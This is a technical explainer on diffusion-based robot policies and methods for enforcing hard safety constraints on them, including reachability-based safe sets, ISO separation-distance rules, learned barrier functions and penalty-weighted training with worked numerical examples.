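# Enforcing hard safety constraints on diffusion-based robot policies

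## How diffusion policies choose actions, and what a hard constraint demands

A robot policy is the rule that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. Many recent policies for robot arms and humanoids are generative, which means they learn a distribution over actions from recorded human demonstrations and sample from it instead of computing one best action. They use the same techniques that produce synthetic images, usually diffusion or its close relative flow matching, and "diffusion policy" often refers to both.

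A hard safety constraint is a condition that must hold at every moment of every run. For example, a gripper must never strike a person or press on a glass with more than a set force. Diffusion policies make this difficult to guarantee because they draw their actions at random.

### From noise to a chunk of actions

Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, gave the method its standard form. The training data consist of pairs. One half of each pair is an observation O, which holds the latest camera images and joint positions. The other half is an action chunk A⁰, the short sequence of commands that the human operator gave next. For each training example the program picks a noise level k at random, adds Gaussian noise ε of the matching size to the chunk, and feeds the spoiled chunk to a neural network together with O and k. The network has to recover the noise, and the loss is its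 mean squared error:

L = MSE( ε, ε_θ(O, A⁰ + ε, k) )

Here ε_θ is the network and θ its weights. The loss has no term for collisions or excessive force, so a demonstrated chunk that grazes a shelf counts as much as one that clears it by a hand's width.

At run time the program starts from a chunk of pure noise, Aᴷ, and works backwards through K denoising steps:

Aᵏ⁻¹ = α ( Aᵏ − γ ε_θ(O, Aᵏ, k) + n )

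Each step subtracts a fraction γ of the estimated noise, adds a little fresh Gaussian noise n, and rescales the result by α. A fixed schedule sets α, γ and the size of n for every k. These steps are purely computational, and only the final A⁰ goes to the robot. A half-denoised chunk can pass through a person's hand without hurting anyone, because the robot never moves along it. On their real robots, Chi and colleagues trained with 100 noise levels but sampled with 10 steps, which took 0.1 seconds on an Nvidia 3080 graphics card.

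The robot executes only the first part of the chunk before the policy takes in a new observation and generates another. Executing more steps at a time makes motion more consistent but slows the robot's reactions. Chi and colleagues found that executing 8 steps worked best on most of their tasks. They generate chunks rather than single actions because successive single draws could belong to different ways of doing the task, making the arm jitter between them.

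*Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (Lipman, 2022) introduced flow matching as a family of methods that includes diffusion as a special case. Flow matching trains the network to predict a velocity. In the common straight-line version, the target velocity at the point tA + (1 − t)z, between a noise sample z and a demonstrated chunk A, is A − z. Sampling starts at a fresh z and follows the learned velocity from t = 0 to t = 1 in a few steps, without adding noise.

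Two recent systems show how large these models are and how many actions they plan at once. *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes a model of about 5 billion parameters that makes espresso and folds laundry. Its flow-matching part produces chunks of 50 actions in 5 denoising steps, and the robot executes 15 or 25 of them before switching to the next chunk. Most of the robots in the experiments run at 50 actions per second, so that is 0.3 or 0.5 seconds of motion. Physical Intelligence released π0.7 in April 2026, and in October it opened a beta service that lets customers fine-tune its latest models and run them from the cloud on their own robots. Boston Dynamics' *Large Behavior Models and Atlas Find New Footing* (2025) describes a network of 450 million parameters that controls the humanoid Atlas. The network, trained with a flow-matching loss, predicts 48 actions, or 1.6 seconds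 of motion, and the robot usually executes 24 of them.

Those 24 actions last 0.8 seconds, during which a hand moving at one metre per second travels 80 centimetres. Other layers of the robot's control may react sooner, but the policy's plan is based on what the cameras showed before the chunk began. A constraint that applies at every moment therefore has to cover the time between plans as well.

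### Two good routes and their average

Suppose a gripper has to pass a bottle on a table, and we reduce the whole action chunk to one number y, the gripper's sideways offset from the bottle in metres as it passes, with left negative. The operator went left in 60% of the demonstrations, at about −0.30 m, and right in the other 40%, at about +0.30 m. Each of these two clusters, called modes, has a standard deviation of 0.03 m.

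A policy trained to output a single offset with the least squared error learns the mean of the data, 0.6 × (−0.30) + 0.4 × 0.30 = −0.06 m, which is roughly where the bottle is. A Gaussian policy, the conventional kind in reinforcement learning, also outputs a spread, but the best-fitting Gaussian has the same mean. Its variance is 0.03² from the scatter within each route plus 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.60² from the distance between the routes, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.295 m. The most likely offset under this policy is one that no operator used, and about 26% of its samples land within 0.10 m of the bottle's centre, where there are almost no demonstrations.

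A diffusion network also minimizes a squared error, so it is fair to wonder why it escapes. The reason is that it computes an average at every noise level separately, and the average changes as the noise falls. Let v be a noisy offset and s the standard deviation of the noise. The odds that the clean offset lay on the right, against the left, are

(0.4 / 0.6) × exp( 2 × 0.30 × v / (0.03² + s²) )

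When the noise is very strong, at s = 1 m, a value of v = +0.10 m carries almost no information about the route. The probability that it came from the right is 41%, and the best estimate of the clean offset is −0.05 m, close to the useless average from before. At s = 0.10 m, the probability that the same value came from the right is 99.4%, and the best estimate is +0.28 m. Sampling runs from high noise to low, so a sample moves toward the middle at first and later toward whichever side it is on. Samples with different starting noise can therefore end on different sides.

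That calculation assumes a perfect network, but Chi and colleagues saw the same behaviour in a trained one on Push-T, a task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. From a position where it could go round the block either way, the policy went left and right about equally often, and it kept to one side within each run. But a policy that can represent several modes may not do so. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained policies that collapsed onto a single mode even with perfectly balanced data.

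It is also doubtful how much handling several modes contributes to the success of these policies. Chi and colleagues measured an average improvement of 46.9% over earlier methods on 15 tasks and counted the handling of several modes among the main advantages. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) reran the comparison on 28 benchmarks. Their one change was to give the plain regression policies the same modern network architectures as the generative ones, and most of the gap disappeared. The rest showed up on a handful of tasks that require high precision, such as insertion. Pan and colleagues attribute it to step-by-step computation combined with noise during training, and hardly at all to the handling of several modes. Common benchmarks may contain few situations like the bottle, where the average of two good actions is a bad one. Ai and colleagues, who train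 on much more mixed data, do treat averaging across modes as a real danger, and they label each episode with its speed and quality to keep different strategies apart. An engineer therefore has to sample a given diffusion policy to find out whether it has a second route in reserve.

### Three promises that all go by the name of safety

In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) tested policies without a safety mechanism. A robot arm sorted blocks beside a person's hand, took blocks out of a hand, and brought a fork to the mouth of a printed face. The policies completed 79% of the runs, but every run contained a safety violation, and on average the robot was in an unsafe state 56% of the time.

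Römer and colleagues count a moment as unsafe if, given limits on how fast the person can move, a contact above the permitted energy was possible, even if none happened, so this figure is not a collision rate. For sorting, the permitted energy was zero, so the robot had to stand still whenever contact was possible. This standard is strict, and the policies had learned only from demonstrations, without being trained to meet it. Still, the experiment shows that a success rate is a poor guide to whether a policy meets a condition at every moment.

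Calling a robot policy safe can imply quite different guarantees. To define them, let x_t be the state of the robot and its surroundings at time t, and let h(x) be a safety function that is positive in allowed states, zero on their boundary and negative outside.

The hard constraint is the strictest: h(x_t) ≥ 0 for every t, in every run.

A chance constraint permits violations up to a stated probability δ: P( h(x_t) < 0 for some t ) ≤ δ. A violation probability means little unless it is specified as per step or per run. For example, a 0.1% probability per time step gives a 26% chance of at least one violation over a run of 300 steps, if the steps are independent.

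An expected-cost constraint assigns a cost c, for instance 1, to each unsafe step and requires the average total cost per run to stay within a budget d. If d is also 1, a policy can complete 99 runs without an unsafe step, spend 100 steps of the next run pressing against someone's arm, and still satisfy the constraint, because its average cost is exactly 1 per run.

A policy that satisfies the hard constraint also satisfies the other two. The reverse inference is weak but sometimes useful. If every run with a violation has a cost of at least 1, Markov's inequality gives P(violation) ≤ d. A budget of d = 0.01 then limits the probability of a violation to 1%, while a budget of 1 or more gives no useful bound. No budget above zero, however small, is equivalent to a hard constraint.

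Generative policies make it harder to get from a probabilistic guarantee to a hard one, because a hard constraint has to hold for every noise sample, including those never drawn in testing. With a Gaussian policy, an engineer can at least use a formula to compute how probable any action is. Liu, Yang and Chen (2026) point out in *Diffusion Policy through Conditional Proximal Policy Optimization* that for diffusion policies the same calculation often takes a great deal of computation or is intractable. An engineer therefore usually cannot compute the probability of an unsafe chunk directly from the network. The remaining options are to draw many chunks and count the unsafe ones, which supports a statement about probability, or to check each chunk before the robot moves, which can support a hard constraint.

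Even a guarantee of "no violation in any run" covers only runs in which its assumptions hold, so a reviewer should ask for a list of them. Römer and colleagues' proof for their safety filter, for example, assumes bounds on the measurement error and on the person's speed and acceleration, so it does not cover someone who moves faster than the assumed limit. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robotic manipulation, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) distinguish between formal guarantees, statistical evidence and empirical evidence, and warn against treating task success as proof of safety. According to them, formal support is weakest for long tasks with a lot of physical contact, which are also the tasks for which people most want these policies.

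There are four places where an engineer can intervene:

- in the training reward, by subtracting a penalty for unsafe actions;
- in a training constraint, by maximizing the task reward while expected cost stays within a budget;
- in the sampling process, by correcting the chunk between denoising steps;
- in the action before execution, by checking the finished action and changing or replacing it if it is unsafe.

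Not every engineer can reach all four places. Someone who runs a policy from a provider's cloud may have no access to the denoising steps, in which case the last place matters most.

### The gripper, the bottle and the arm

The bottle from above, with one addition, makes a test case small enough to work through by hand for each of these interventions. The policy has learned both routes correctly and draws its offset from

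p(y) = 0.6 N(−0.30, 0.03²) + 0.4 N(+0.30, 0.03²)

where N(μ, σ²) is a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, in metres. Then a person lays an arm on the table to the left of the bottle. The arm blocks that side completely, and only offsets of at least +0.10 m are now safe. None of the demonstrations contained an arm, and for simplicity the policy's distribution does not react to it at all: six samples in ten still go left.

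## Writing the safety requirement as a set of allowed states

Some safety requirements are easy to write as formulas. In the gripper and bottle example, with a person's arm blocking the left side, the safety function is h(y) = y − 0.10, which is zero or positive for every allowed offset y. If a robot must stay at least 0.20 m from a person, h(x) is the distance between them minus 0.20 m. A joint that may turn only between q_min and q_max needs two functions, q − q_min and q_max − q. For a limit on contact energy, h(x) = E_max − ½mv², where E_max is the permitted energy, v is the speed of the part that could hit someone, and m is the effective mass of that part.

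A real robot has many such functions, and all of them must stay at or above zero at the same time. This is true exactly when the smallest one is at or above zero, so an engineer can use their minimum as a single h(x). If a requirement allows a choice, such as "keep your distance or move gently", the engineer can represent it with the larger of the two functions. The safe set is then all states x with h(x) ≥ 0. The robot must also be able to stay inside that set, which the most obvious choices of h(x) do not guarantee.

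### Why "not in collision now" is too weak

Suppose an arm is 0.30 m from a wall and moving toward it at 1 m/s. A safety function that measures the distance to the wall gives +0.30. But the controller takes 0.1 s to react, and the brakes then decelerate the arm at 2 m/s². The arm travels 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m during the delay and 1²/(2 × 2) = 0.25 m while braking, so it needs 0.35 m to stop. If braking is all it can do, a collision is already certain, but a check based on this function would not detect a problem until the arm hit the wall.

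A usable safe set leaves such states out. It has to be control-invariant, which means that from every state in the set, some permitted action keeps the robot inside. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* that the set of states that have not failed yet generally lacks this property. The standard way to repair it is Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. It starts from a margin ℓ(x), which is negative if the robot has failed in state x, and looks for a function V that satisfies

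V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over a of V(f(x, a)) }

where f(x, a) is the state that follows x after action a. V(x) is the worst margin the robot will ever meet if it acts as well as possible from now on. For the arm at the wall, ℓ is +0.30 and V is −0.05. The states with V(x) ≥ 0 form the largest control-invariant set that contains no failures.

The computation needed to find V exactly grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions, which makes it infeasible for an arm with seven joints. Engineers either approximate V or use a smaller set built around one manoeuvre, usually braking, that they can analyse by hand.

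### Braking for someone who keeps walking

The person may also be moving toward the arm. The arm above takes 0.6 s to stop, 0.1 s for the delay and 0.5 s for braking, and travels 0.35 m. Someone approaching at 1.6 m/s covers 0.96 m in that time, so the arm has to start reacting when they are at least 0.35 + 0.96 = 1.31 m apart. If the arm moves at half the speed, it stops in 0.35 s and the required gap shrinks to 0.67 m.

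This gives a safety function that takes speed into account: h(x) = D − N(x). D is the current gap, and N(x) is the maximum combined distance the robot and person can travel before the robot stops, if it starts braking now. While the robot brakes, D shrinks no faster than N as long as the person stays within the assumed speed. So h(x) cannot fall, and the set is control-invariant. The state x has to include any command already on its way to the motors, or N will be wrong during the delay.

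A person can still walk up and touch a robot after it has stopped. No robot can prevent this, so no control-invariant set can guarantee that contact never happens. The standard that Römer and colleagues use avoids this problem by setting an energy limit. Even if the limit is zero, a stationary robot counts as safe at any distance.

The policy cannot control braking because it replans too slowly. If the arm could start braking only at the next plan, which for Atlas usually comes after 0.8 s, it would travel up to 1.05 m before stopping while the person covered 2.08 m, so the gap would need to be 3.13 m. The 0.1 s in the example assumes that a separate, faster layer monitors the gap while a chunk is running.

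### The two industrial rules

Factories already work with rules of this kind. The reference text is ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016), usually cited as ISO/TS 15066. One of its methods, speed and separation monitoring, requires the robot to stop before a person can reach it. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, a study of camera systems that slow a robot when people come near, give its formula for the minimum distance:

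S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The first three terms are the braking calculation above, and the rest are margins. Where no sensor measures the person's speed, the rule assumes 1.6 m/s for separations above 0.5 m and 2.0 m/s below that. For the margins, we can use the errors that Bricher and Müller measured with a depth camera and a KUKA arm.

| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
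| S_h | ground the person covers until the robot stands still | 0.96 m |
| S_r | robot's travel during the delay | 0.10 m |
| S_s | robot's travel while braking | 0.25 m |
| C | how far a body part can reach in before the sensor registers it | 0 m |
| Z_d | error in the person's measured position | 0.15 m |
| Z_r | error in the robot's own position | 0.015 m |
| S_p | minimum distance | about 1.48 m |

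C is zero here because a depth camera monitors a whole volume, and Bricher and Müller include the camera's error in Z_d. For a light curtain that detects objects 30 mm wide, C would be 8 × (30 − 14) = 128 mm. If the controller can stray from the commanded path, the largest tracking error is also added to the total.

The 0.15 m figure applies within about 4 m of the camera. Bricher and Müller obtained their error bounds by adding one standard deviation to the average error, so larger errors will occur, and a hard constraint needs a bound that covers them. No margin helps when the system doesn't detect the person at all, which happened in certain poses with one of the four detection methods they tried. Their image processing was also slow, so the margin could need almost 1.4 m more just to cover the person's movement during the system's reaction time.

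Power and force limiting, the other main method, permits contact but limits how hard it may be, with separate thresholds for different parts of the body. ISO distinguishes transient contact, where the body part can recoil, from quasi-static contact, where the robot clamps the body part against something. According to the 2016 text, the thresholds will probably change in later editions.

Turning a force threshold into an h(x) requires measurement, because the force depends on the tool and on the arm's pose. Bricher and Müller drove their arm into a force gauge at five speeds, ten times each, and derived a maximum speed for each body part. They then combined the two methods, so that the robot slows to a harmless speed instead of stopping when someone comes near. If that speed is 0.5 m/s, our arm needs 0.35 s and 0.29 m to slow down from 1 m/s. The person covers 0.56 m in that time, so the required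 gap before margins falls from 1.31 m to 0.85 m. In their screw-tightening test, the best version finished over 15% faster than with a laser scanner. The test involved one person and one task, and Bricher and Müller do not present the system as certified safety equipment.

In February 2025, a new edition of ISO 10218-2, the main standard for robot installations, incorporated these rules. The foreword of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* lists the addition of content from ISO/TS 15066 among its main changes. The main text has a clause on each method. The annex with the separation distance is normative, so anyone who claims compliance must follow it, while the annex with the contact limits is informative, meaning it is guidance. According to The Robot Report, Part 1, which covers the robot itself, also absorbed some of the older text. ISO still lists ISO/TS 15066, published in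 2016, as current, so a reviewer may see either document cited in a safety file.

The new edition applies to industrial workplaces where the operators are working adults and public access is restricted or prohibited. It excludes household products, service robots that the public can approach, and aids for people with physical impairments. It therefore does not cover many of the jobs people want generative policies for, such as folding laundry at home or feeding someone who cannot hold a fork. Engineers can still use the standard's formulas for these jobs, but they cannot claim compliance with it.

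### When nobody can write the formula

A robot arm has to lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling them. This requirement has no practical formula in terms of joint angles, and no sensor measures the shape of a soft bag, but anyone can tell from a picture whether there are Skittles on the table. Nakamura and colleagues built a safety function, LatentCBF, from such judgments.

They first trained a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers z, the latent state, and predicts how an action will change z. The training data was 735 recordings, which included runs of the policy, random actions and exploration by a human operator. They trained a second network to compute a margin ℓ(z), using images labelled as spilled or not spilled. They then used reinforcement learning inside the world model to learn an estimate Q(z, a) of how safe the future can still be after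 action a, along with a safety policy that picks the safest action. This last stage approximates the reachability equation above, so people don't have to label the states in which nothing has spilled yet but a spill is already unavoidable.

Earlier filters of this type had two weaknesses. First, the margin ℓ came from an ordinary classifier, whose output is flat almost everywhere and drops steeply at the edge of failure, so nearly all actions looked equally safe until the last moment. Nakamura and colleagues added a training penalty that keeps the slope of ℓ moderate on the lines between safe and failed examples. In a driving simulation, this cut the largest jump in a single time step from 1.2 to 0.17. Second, Q was trained only on the safety policy's cautious actions, although it is used to evaluate the task policy's actions. They therefore took half of the training data from each policy.

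Nakamura and colleagues also prove that if the margin changes gradually between nearby states, so does the value function, but the proof requires γL_f < 1. γ is the discount factor, and L_f is the largest factor by which one time step can multiply the distance between two nearby states. With the γ of 0.995 from their experiments, L_f would have to stay below about 1.005. A grasp that either holds or slips will break that condition. They acknowledge that the condition may fail in a latent space, and they claim no formal guarantee for the filter.

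The test used a diffusion policy trained on 215 demonstrations that deliberately included bad grasps at the closed end of the bag as well as good ones at the open end. Each filter ran 60 times, 20 from each of three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Least-restrictive | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF without the slope penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
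| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The least-restrictive filter prevented every spill but did not help the robot complete the task. It leaves the diffusion policy's action alone as long as Q is above a threshold, and otherwise replaces the whole action with the safety policy's. The safety policy is meant only to prevent spills, which it can do by leaving the bag on the table. So when the diffusion policy attempted a bad grasp, the filter prevented the spill but usually prevented the lift too. LatentCBF instead samples thousands of actions, keeps those that satisfy a control-barrier condition on how fast the safety value may fall, and executes the one closest to the diffusion policy's action. In a separate test with a fixed diagonal lift, it removed the dangerous upward part of the motion and let the robot slide the bag along the table. A version whose Q was not trained on task actions spilled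 in 20% of those trials.

Zero spills in 60 trials is encouraging, but it is compatible with a true spill rate of up to about 5%. The margin function also makes mistakes. In the driving simulation, where the right answer was known, the smooth version had an F1 score of 0.991 (an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect), but it classified 1% of all frames as safe when the car was inside an obstacle. Only about 14% of frames showed a failure, so it missed roughly one failure frame in 14. A reviewer should ask for the share of failure frames missed, because safe frames dominate the overall score.

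### Safety scores from captions

An alternative to labelling is to use a ready-made vision-language model such as OpenAI's CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a sentence. A program can compare each camera frame with "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier" and treat the match as a danger score. This score may not measure danger, and even a good one would supply only the margin ℓ, so someone would still have to compute V.

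*Seeing Before Colliding* (Tetteh and Fleming, June 2026) reported that CLIP's danger score rises several steps before a collision in a simulated race. Their follow-up three months later, *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, found no such warning. It measured how often the score was higher shortly before a contact than at other moments. The result was between 0.20 and 0.46, where chance would give 0.5, so the score tended to be lower before a contact. Training with CLIP signals still reduced the share of very high-cost episodes from 31.6% to 19.4% in the hardest of three driving settings, but raised it from 14.0% to 32.7% in the easiest.

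Their third paper, *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, from October, examined what the score does measure. Tetteh and Fleming recorded 180 episodes by policies that never received the score, so it could not influence the driving. This time they used a confidence value, computed as the match with four "safe" captions minus the match with four "danger" captions. The value began to fall about 20 steps before contact, even compared with moments when the hazards were in similar positions, so it does carry information about what is coming. But the fall averaged 1.37 standard deviations when the nearest hazard was far away and only 0.34, not clearly different from zero, when it was close. A hazard detector should show the opposite pattern, though they did not formally test the difference between the two figures.

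Their explanation is that the captions mostly describe the same scene, a racecar on a track, and that a car that has drifted out of line stops resembling that scene, often well before any barrier comes into view. Tests with changed captions supported this. A score that did not distinguish safe from dangerous captions kept 73% of the effect. Negating the safe captions barely changed the effect, and using captions about unrelated scenes reversed it.

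Tetteh and Fleming repeated the training in the hardest setting with the confidence value fixed at a constant, so it no longer depended on the current image. Very costly episodes made up 28.1% of the total without CLIP, 19.2% with the real confidence value and 17.6% with the constant. The experiment was too small to measure the improvement precisely, but it does show that a lower accident rate does not prove that the score detects hazards.

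These results come from simulated vehicles and mainly from one small version of CLIP. With a larger version, the danger score did rise before contact, but nobody has yet tested whether it was responding to the hazard. Only the driver's view showed a clear effect on the racetrack, and only overhead views did in a simple navigation task, so an engineer who moves the camera has to validate the score again.

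## Penalizing unsafe actions in the training reward

The simplest way to discourage unsafe actions is to charge for them during training. An engineer takes a policy p that has learned from demonstrations, lets it practise, usually in simulation, and adjusts it so that it earns more reward and runs up less cost. The adjusted policy π should maximize

J(π) = E[r] − λ E[c] − β KL(π ‖ p)

Here r is the task reward of an action chunk and c is its cost, both averaged over the chunks that π draws. The multiplier λ sets how much reward one unit of cost cancels. For now the engineer picks λ by hand, though an algorithm can adjust it to meet a cost budget. KL(π ‖ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/p) over actions drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π puts more probability on actions that are unlikely under p. The temperature β sets the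 weight of this term. Without the term, training could pull the policy away from the demonstrated motions toward any actions that score well.

### The best policy under a fixed penalty

This objective has an exact solution, and a few lines of algebra are enough to find it. All three terms are averages over π, so they fit into one:

J(π) = −β E[ log( π(y) / ( p(y) exp((r(y) − λc(y))/β) ) ) ]

The expression under π(y) does not sum to 1, so it is not yet a probability distribution. Dividing it by its total, Z, gives one:

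π*(y) = p(y) exp((r(y) − λc(y))/β) / Z

Substituting this back gives J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). Only the KL divergence depends on π, and it is smallest when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore the original one with every action reweighted by exp((r − λc)/β).

In the gripper example, let β = 1, give both sides the same reward, and charge a cost of 1 for any offset below +0.10 m, where the person's arm is. The reward cancels, and the share of unsafe choices is

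0.6 e^(−λ) / ( 0.6 e^(−λ) + 0.4 )

| λ | Unsafe share per decision | Chance of at least one violation in 100 independent decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | almost 100% |
| 3 | 6.9% | 99.9% |
| 6 | 0.37% | 31% |
| 10 | 0.0068% | 0.7% |

An exponential is never zero, so no finite λ removes the left route. Even λ = 10 leaves a 49% chance of at least one violation over 10,000 such decisions. The remaining violations are also as severe as before. Every offset in the left cluster receives the same penalty, so the penalty makes the cluster less likely without moving it, and a sample that still goes left heads for −0.30 m, into the arm.

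The result also depends heavily on the demonstrations. If only one operator in a thousand had gone right, λ = 6 would leave 71% of the choices unsafe, because the penalty can only rescale the original policy's probabilities.

### When a penalty is large enough

In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) analyzed whole runs instead of single decisions. They studied training that rewards entropy, or randomness in the choice of action. With a finite set of actions, this is equivalent to penalizing the KL divergence from a policy that picks uniformly at random. They proved that a large enough penalty on unsafe actions pushes the probability of each one below any chosen level, but no finite penalty brings it to zero. The penalty also has to grow with the temperature. In the gripper example, raising β from 1 to 2 at λ = 6 brings the unsafe share back to 6.9%.

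They found that a finite penalty can guarantee that the single most likely action is safe. For the gripper, this requires λ to exceed ln 1.5, or about 0.41. At that value, half of all samples still go left, so the guarantee helps only if the robot executes the most likely action. That action is easy to find for a Gaussian policy, where it is the mean, but hard to find for a diffusion policy, whose action probabilities take a lot of computation.

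Without the KL term, any penalty above some finite threshold makes every optimal controller both safe and as good at the task as any safe controller can be, as *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proved. The proof assumes a deterministic system and an upper limit on how long a failure can take once it has become unavoidable, and it covers only a tolerance of zero. For the gripper with β = 0, any λ above the extra reward from the unsafe side would be enough.

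The required penalty can be surprisingly large. In one satellite simulation, the reward was 1 for being near the target orbit at any speed, including speeds at which a crash was already certain, and the penalty had to reach 111 before the controller was safe everywhere. The threshold also grows with delay. If T steps pass between the moment a failure becomes unavoidable and the failure itself, the threshold includes a factor of 1/γ^T, where γ is the discount factor on future reward. With γ = 0.9 and T = 50, that factor is about 194. It is therefore better to apply the penalty early, for example when the gap to a person drops below the stopping distance, than to wait for contact.

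The zero tolerance also matters, because a fixed penalty can be exact for a ban on unsafe actions but is poorly suited to limiting how often they occur. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which argues against fixed penalties in deep learning, gives a small counterexample: minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε. If a penalty c sin x replaces the constraint, every c below 1 gives x = π/2, which violates the constraint, and every c above 1 gives x = 0, which satisfies it but makes cos x larger than necessary. No c gives the right answer, arcsin ε. The counterexample requires ε > 0. At ε = 0 the right answer is x = 0, and any c above 1 gives it, in agreement with the satellite paper.

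In practice, a very large penalty can stop the policy from exploring and make the optimization numerically unstable, so this result doesn't necessarily favor an enormous penalty and no KL term. The proof also doesn't cover neural networks, because changing a network's estimate for unsafe states also changes its estimate for safe ones. *Safe Value Functions* leaves open whether any finite penalty is enough for neural networks.

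So engineers search for a workable λ by trial and error, and each trial is a full training run. In an example that Ramirez and colleagues reproduce, where half of a network's parameters had to be zero, the search took seven runs. They also point out that lowering λ has the same effect as relaxing a stated limit but is less visible, because it looks like routine tuning. A reviewer can learn almost nothing about safety from the value of λ alone and should ask for the resulting violation rate.

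### Training without differentiating through the sampler

The formula for π* describes the ideal policy, but a network still has to learn it. The direct approach is to compute how the reward changes with the network's weights, which means passing a gradient back through every denoising step. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Soft Diffusion Actor-Critic* that this takes a lot of memory and computation, and that the gradient may vanish or explode. Ordinary diffusion training avoids this backpropagation through the denoising steps, but it needs examples drawn from π*, and the demonstrations came from p.

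Reweighting solves this. The program draws actions from the existing policy p, and a critic, a network that estimates total future reward, gives each action a score Q. The denoising network then trains on these actions as usual, except that the program multiplies each action's error by exp(Q/β). Averaging over p with these weights is the same, up to the constant Z, as averaging over π* without them. Suppose λ = 3 and, of ten gripper samples, six go left and four go right. Each left sample has a weight of 0.05 and each right sample has a weight of 1. The totals are 0.30 and 4, so the network trains as if 7% of its examples went left.

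*X-NavDP* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used this method to improve a diffusion policy that steers wheeled, four-legged and humanoid robots. It made two changes that also matter for safety penalties. First, it compared each candidate only with others from the same situation, because weights computed across a mixed batch favour easy situations, where every score is high. Second, it created more varied candidates, because reweighting cannot favour a motion that was never sampled. It did this by mixing in paths that the policy generates without a goal and sometimes flipping the result sideways or backwards. Success in simulation rose from 61.20% to 84.28%, and in difficult real layouts from 10% to 65%. These results show that the method works on a real robot policy, though they measure success rather than safety violations.

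If all the candidates in a situation are unsafe, comparing them with each other still gives the least bad one the largest weight, and the network learns to imitate it.

Methods like this one usually measure the KL divergence from the latest version of the policy, rather than from the original as in the objective J. Two rounds at λ = 3 then have the same effect on the gripper as one round at λ = 6. The unsafe share can keep falling with every round but never reaches zero, and the KL term no longer ties the policy to the demonstrations.

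Liu and colleagues avoid the sampler in another way. They draw an action from a flow-matching policy, add a small Gaussian correction, and use PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to improve only the correction, whose probability is easy to compute. They then train the flow-matching network on the corrected actions and repeat the cycle. Here too, the reward could include a penalty for unsafe actions.

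### Predicting the first violation

*Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (Simsir, Demiray and Oguz, October 2026) combines weighted training with a penalty for approaching danger. Its method, RADPO, trains a diffusion policy from scratch by trial and error, without demonstrations or a model of the robot's dynamics.

It rests on a first-hit value F(x), which a set of eight networks learns to estimate:

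F(x_t) = E[ 1 if c_t > 0, otherwise γ_c F(x_{t+1}) ]

F is the average of γ_c^k, where k is the number of steps until the first violation. A run that ends without a violation contributes zero. With the paper's γ_c of 0.9, a violation that is certain to happen in ten steps gives F = 0.35, and so does a 35% chance of an immediate one. F is therefore not a probability. It depends on what the policy is likely to do, whereas the reachability function V of the previous section assumes that the robot acts as safely as it can. A low F does not show that the robot could avoid a violation if it had to.

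The program subtracts this value from the reward at each step:

r̃_t = r_t − κ λ F(x_{t+1})

where κ is a fixed coefficient, set separately for each task. A robot that moves toward a hazard starts paying before it gets there. F covers only the first violation, but because the robot pays at every step, repeated violations still add up. Simsir and colleagues prove that the discounted sum of F is at least as large as the discounted number of future unsafe steps and, with their settings, at most 11 times as large. The proof assumes exact values for a fixed policy. The real networks learn from stored experience, much of it from older versions of the policy.

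The multiplier adapts to the costs that training episodes actually incur:

λ ← λ + η (Ĵ − d) / d, kept between 0 and 10

Ĵ is the recent average cost per episode, d is the budget, and η is a step size. When Ĵ is twice d, λ rises by η. As long as λ never reaches its upper limit, the long-run average of Ĵ cannot stay above d. This bound applies to averages during training, not to any particular episode or the finished policy.

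To update the actor, the program draws 32 candidate actions per state and scores them with a critic trained on r̃. It then rescales the scores, clips them to between −3 and 3, and weights each candidate by the exponential of its clipped score. In any one update, the best candidate's weight is therefore at most e⁶, or about 403, times the worst candidate's, however large the penalty is.

The tests used ten simulated tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard benchmark, with six random seeds each. In four tasks, a simple robot or a car either drives to targets among hazard zones or drives in circles between two virtual walls. In the other six, simulated bodies such as a humanoid or a four-legged "ant" must move without exceeding a speed limit. Each episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, and the budget was 25, so a policy could spend 2.5% of a full episode in violation and still comply.

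Training on reward alone generally led to severe violations, and RADPO reduced them substantially. On both circling tasks, it had a higher average return and a lower average cost than all five competing methods, and on both target tasks it had the highest return. On four of the speed-limit tasks, no competitor beat it on both return and cost, but on Ant and Hopper some did. These comparisons deserve some caution because Simsir and colleagues tuned five of RADPO's settings for each task, while one competitor, PPO-Lagrangian, had no such tuning.

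They also tested the design by replacing parts of it on three tasks. When the penalty covered only actual violations and not approaching them, the car in the target task had higher returns but consistently exceeded the budget. Replacing F with an ordinary estimate of discounted future cost gave that car lower returns and more violations. On the circling task, all these versions had similar returns, but RADPO had the fewest violations. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, RADPO had the lowest cost but somewhat lower returns.

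One version left the reward unchanged and subtracted the cost estimate directly from the candidates' scores, which looks equivalent on paper because exp((r − λc)/β) does not depend on where the subtraction happens. During training, however, returns on the car task fell sharply and only partly recovered, and returns on the circling task fell and never recovered. On HalfCheetah, the policy kept a higher return with its cost near the budget.

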